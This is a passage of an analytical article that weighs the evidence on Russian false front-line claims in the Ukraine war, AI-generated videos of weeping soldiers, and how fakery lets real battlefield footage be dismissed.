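ISW says Putin used the call to emphasize the capture. *Asesor* (2026), from the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster RT, also reported that he had told Trump about it. That is probably right, since Putin is unlikely to have described the front without mentioning the previous day's big announcement. But in the Kremlin's English text, Ushakov makes the comment about the city himself and doesn't attribute it to Putin. He also doesn't report any reply from Trump about the front, only that Trump wanted the war to end as soon as possible.

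ISW thought the Kremlin had expected a call around US Independence Day and had arranged Putin's 3 July meetings with his commanders with the call in mind, according to Radio Svoboda's Ukrainian service. Ushakov said the Americans had asked for the call. Both accounts can be true if Moscow knew the request was coming.

Trump also spoke to Zelensky that day, so he could have heard Ukraine's account. Zelensky publicly denied that the city had fallen and offered to meet Putin there, UNN reported.

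Two days later, the Russian newspaper Izvestia said in a headline that the Russian advance had overturned the political calculations before the NATO summit. There is little sign of that in Washington. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site Vlasti.net, ISW noted on 5 July that the Trump administration had recently been acknowledging Ukrainian successes more often, including long-range strikes on Russian energy and logistics. This was before the call, so it may explain why Moscow wanted to change American minds, but it isn't evidence that the attempt failed.

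Ushakov mentions no video. The flag clips from Kostiantynivka, some of them suspect, had appeared before the call, and they gave television channels something to show with the announcement. But Trump didn't need a clip if he was willing to take Putin's word for it, and otherwise he could ask US intelligence agencies, which have much better evidence than flag videos on Telegram.

### The peace talks

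On 21 October Putin met Trump's special envoy, Steve Witkoff, in St Petersburg. According to NV, Ushakov said afterwards that Putin had given Witkoff an "objective picture" of the front, where Russia supposedly had "full strategic initiative". NV's account doesn't mention any footage, although the Dobropillia clip, which the ministry had published only days earlier, would have been an obvious thing to show him.

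Three-sided talks opened in Abu Dhabi on 10 November, the first since February. The day before, Zelensky said that Ukrainian successes at the front were strengthening Kyiv's position, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Ukrainian battlefield successes strengthen Kyiv's position in talks* (2026). Meduza's *Zelensky says Russian delegation claimed to control parts of Donbas still held* (2026) reports his statement that Russian officers and intelligence officials in the delegation had insisted "in all seriousness" that they already occupied half of the Donbas territory that Ukraine still held.

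Russian officials often say that a peace settlement must reflect the "realities on the ground", which gives them a reason to exaggerate Russia's gains. In an assessment of 11 November, summarized by Vlasti.net, ISW predicted that Moscow would claim many more non-existent advances over the winter and in the spring of 2027, and would try to make its invented front line the starting point for talks about territory.

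The tactic makes some sense. A demand that Ukraine hand over the rest of the Donbas covers a great deal of land that Russia has failed to take. The demand would seem much smaller if Russia already held half of that land, and a mediator who believed it did might propose a compromise based on a false front line.

The Russian claims don't seem to have persuaded the American side in Abu Dhabi, whose opinion mattered most that week. According to Zelensky's fuller account on Vlasti.net, the Ukrainian team answered that it had videos, images and other evidence that Ukraine controlled the land, and the Americans confirmed Ukraine's assessment. But Zelensky was relaying a report from his own negotiators, and he had every reason to present the Americans as agreeing with him.

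According to NV, ISW said on 15 November that Putin and Gerasimov had repeatedly used the army's "pretty reports" to press the United States, Ukraine and its allies to accept Russia's maximum territorial demands, most recently in Abu Dhabi. In NV's account, ISW was referring to false reports in general. A flag video may have supported some of those reports at lower levels of command, but nobody has shown that one influenced the talks.

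The outcome of the talks also doesn't show whether the videos persuaded anyone outside Russia. The talks produced a prisoner exchange but no ceasefire, and Zelensky said the Russian delegation claimed to have no authority to agree to one, according to OSNT.IN's *Russia-Ukraine War Weekly Report, Week 46* (2026).

American policy could also move towards Russia's demands without anyone in Washington believing Russia's map, because a negotiator who knows exactly where the front line is may still think that giving up land is the quickest way to end the war. Around the time of the talks, Vlasti.net carried headlines about reports in the Economist and the Telegraph that the United States had proposed boundary changes to get a deal and that Ukraine had refused. Even if Ukraine did make concessions, that would not show that Russian fakes had caused them.

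### The weeping soldiers

AI-generated videos of weeping or surrendering Ukrainian soldiers spread in November 2025, during the battle for Pokrovsk, and reached a foreign audience. In one, a tearful young man in the back of a military vehicle says he is 23 and on his way to the town of Chasiv Yar. Ukraine's minimum conscription age is 25, so he can't be an ordinary conscript. He also has the face of a Russian streamer from St Petersburg, according to *Fact check* (2025) by the German international broadcaster DW.

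DW found this video in a dozen languages. One post on a Hungarian account on X had at least 1.8 million views. The clip seems to have come from a TikTok account called @fantomoko, which had posted dozens of similar ones. Most of those had only a few thousand views, but the most popular had more than 2.1 million. AI made it easy to post dozens of clips, so whoever ran the account didn't need to be good at predicting which ones would spread.

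These videos are easier for foreigners to follow than ones showing a flag in a ruined village, because a viewer in Budapest can feel sorry for a crying boy without knowing where Chasiv Yar is. They are also harder to disprove, because nobody can geolocate the inside of a truck and because Ukraine does have reluctant soldiers, a real problem that the clips exaggerate.

*Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by the news agency AFP for the German-Austrian fact-checking network GADMO, examined more than 70 accounts that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. AFP also found the clips on the website of a Russian weekly and in a Serbian tabloid, according to Prothom Alo.

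Still, view counts do not measure persuasion. One person may account for several views, and some people watch a clip because they have heard that it is fake. Carole Grimaud, a researcher at Aix-Marseille University, told AFP that the impact of a fake video is difficult to measure, though repetition might change people's perceptions. There is far better evidence of reach for these videos than for the flag clips, but only slightly better evidence that they persuaded anyone.

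### Who made them?

Nobody has established that the Russian state made the weeping-soldier videos. The creators "carefully erase" their tracks, according to Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. He told AFP that pro-Russian or sympathetic accounts in several languages spread the clips, but not necessarily in a coordinated way. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, thought coordination remained possible because the videos were similar across platforms.

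Lee also suggested a more ordinary motive, that some people may have been trying to make money from TikTok views. This is quite plausible, because a video of a crying soldier attracts attention whatever its maker thinks about the war. AFP also found many tutorials, especially in Russian, on how to remove the watermark from Sora 2 videos.

The evidence of a state connection is better for Rezident, a Telegram channel that spread the clips and poses as a Ukrainian insider. It belongs to a group reportedly linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, though even this link doesn't establish who made the videos. According to GADMO, the analysis firm OpenMinds found that such channels have few connections to real Ukrainian ones and mainly give Russian readers a distorted picture of Ukraine.

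Anonymous accounts can help a government avoid blame. Western governments sanctioned RT and Sputnik, the Russian state's main foreign broadcasters, soon after the full-scale invasion began. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, says in BBC News' *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026) that AI video campaigns give "plausible deniability" and are harder to counter. That would give Moscow a reason to use them, but anonymity also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a hidden state campaign from volunteers and people chasing clicks.

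Pro-Ukrainian accounts make such videos too. AFP found TikTok clips, many with signs of AI, in which supposed Russian soldiers complain about their equipment or question why they are fighting.

The largest count comes from Sensity AI, a company that sells deepfake detection. Its researchers identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos that they considered part of a single system, according to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*. Videos aimed at soldiers present resistance as futile and the front as collapsing. Those aimed at Ukrainian civilians encourage exhaustion and acceptance of Russian conditions, and those aimed at Western viewers attack Ukrainian refugees and the value of helping Ukraine.

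If Sensity is right, faked flag videos are a small part of a much larger output. But Ukrinform took the findings from the Center for Countering Disinformation, the same Ukrainian government body that called the Pyskunivka clip synthetic. Its summary doesn't explain how Sensity decided that the videos belonged together or how many people watched them. A thousand videos with similar themes could come from one organisation or from many people copying whatever was popular.

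### When real footage looks fake

Fakes can do damage even if nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to reject genuine footage. Researchers often call this the "liar's dividend". The Center for Countering Disinformation thinks Russia's ultimate goal is to create so much confusion that people can dismiss any truth as a deepfake, but Russia could benefit from the confusion without having planned it.

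Russia claimed the city of Kupiansk, which Ukraine insisted it still held, and then claimed a nearby town as well. A Ukrainian officer responded with videos of himself walking around the town, and Russians accused him of using AI, according to *'Not AI'* by RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Making that accusation was much easier than filming in a front-line town. RFE/RL's short summary does not name the officer or the town, so the footage is hard to check independently.

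Ukrainians make the same accusation. On 1 September 2026, Ukraine's 21st Separate Mechanized Brigade said that a video of the "liberation" of Mohrytsia, a village in Sumy region, was AI-generated, and responded with footage of its own soldiers on a village street. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claimed It Captured Mohrytsia* repeats the brigade's account but gives no technical evidence that the Russian video is fake. The brigade may well be right, but a neutral viewer sees a video from each army, and both armies say they hold the village.

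Ukraine has more to lose from this kind of doubt. In Abu Dhabi its negotiators offered videos as proof that Russia did not hold the land it claimed. The Americans could compare the videos with their own intelligence, but newspaper readers can't, and every report about AI-faked flags gives them another reason to distrust even genuine footage from the front.

If the town is safe enough, an identifiable officer can support his claim by taking a journalist with him or making a live call from a street that somebody else has chosen. A faceless soldier in a drone clip can't do either, so the best response to an accusation of fakery is usually evidence that doesn't depend on the original video.
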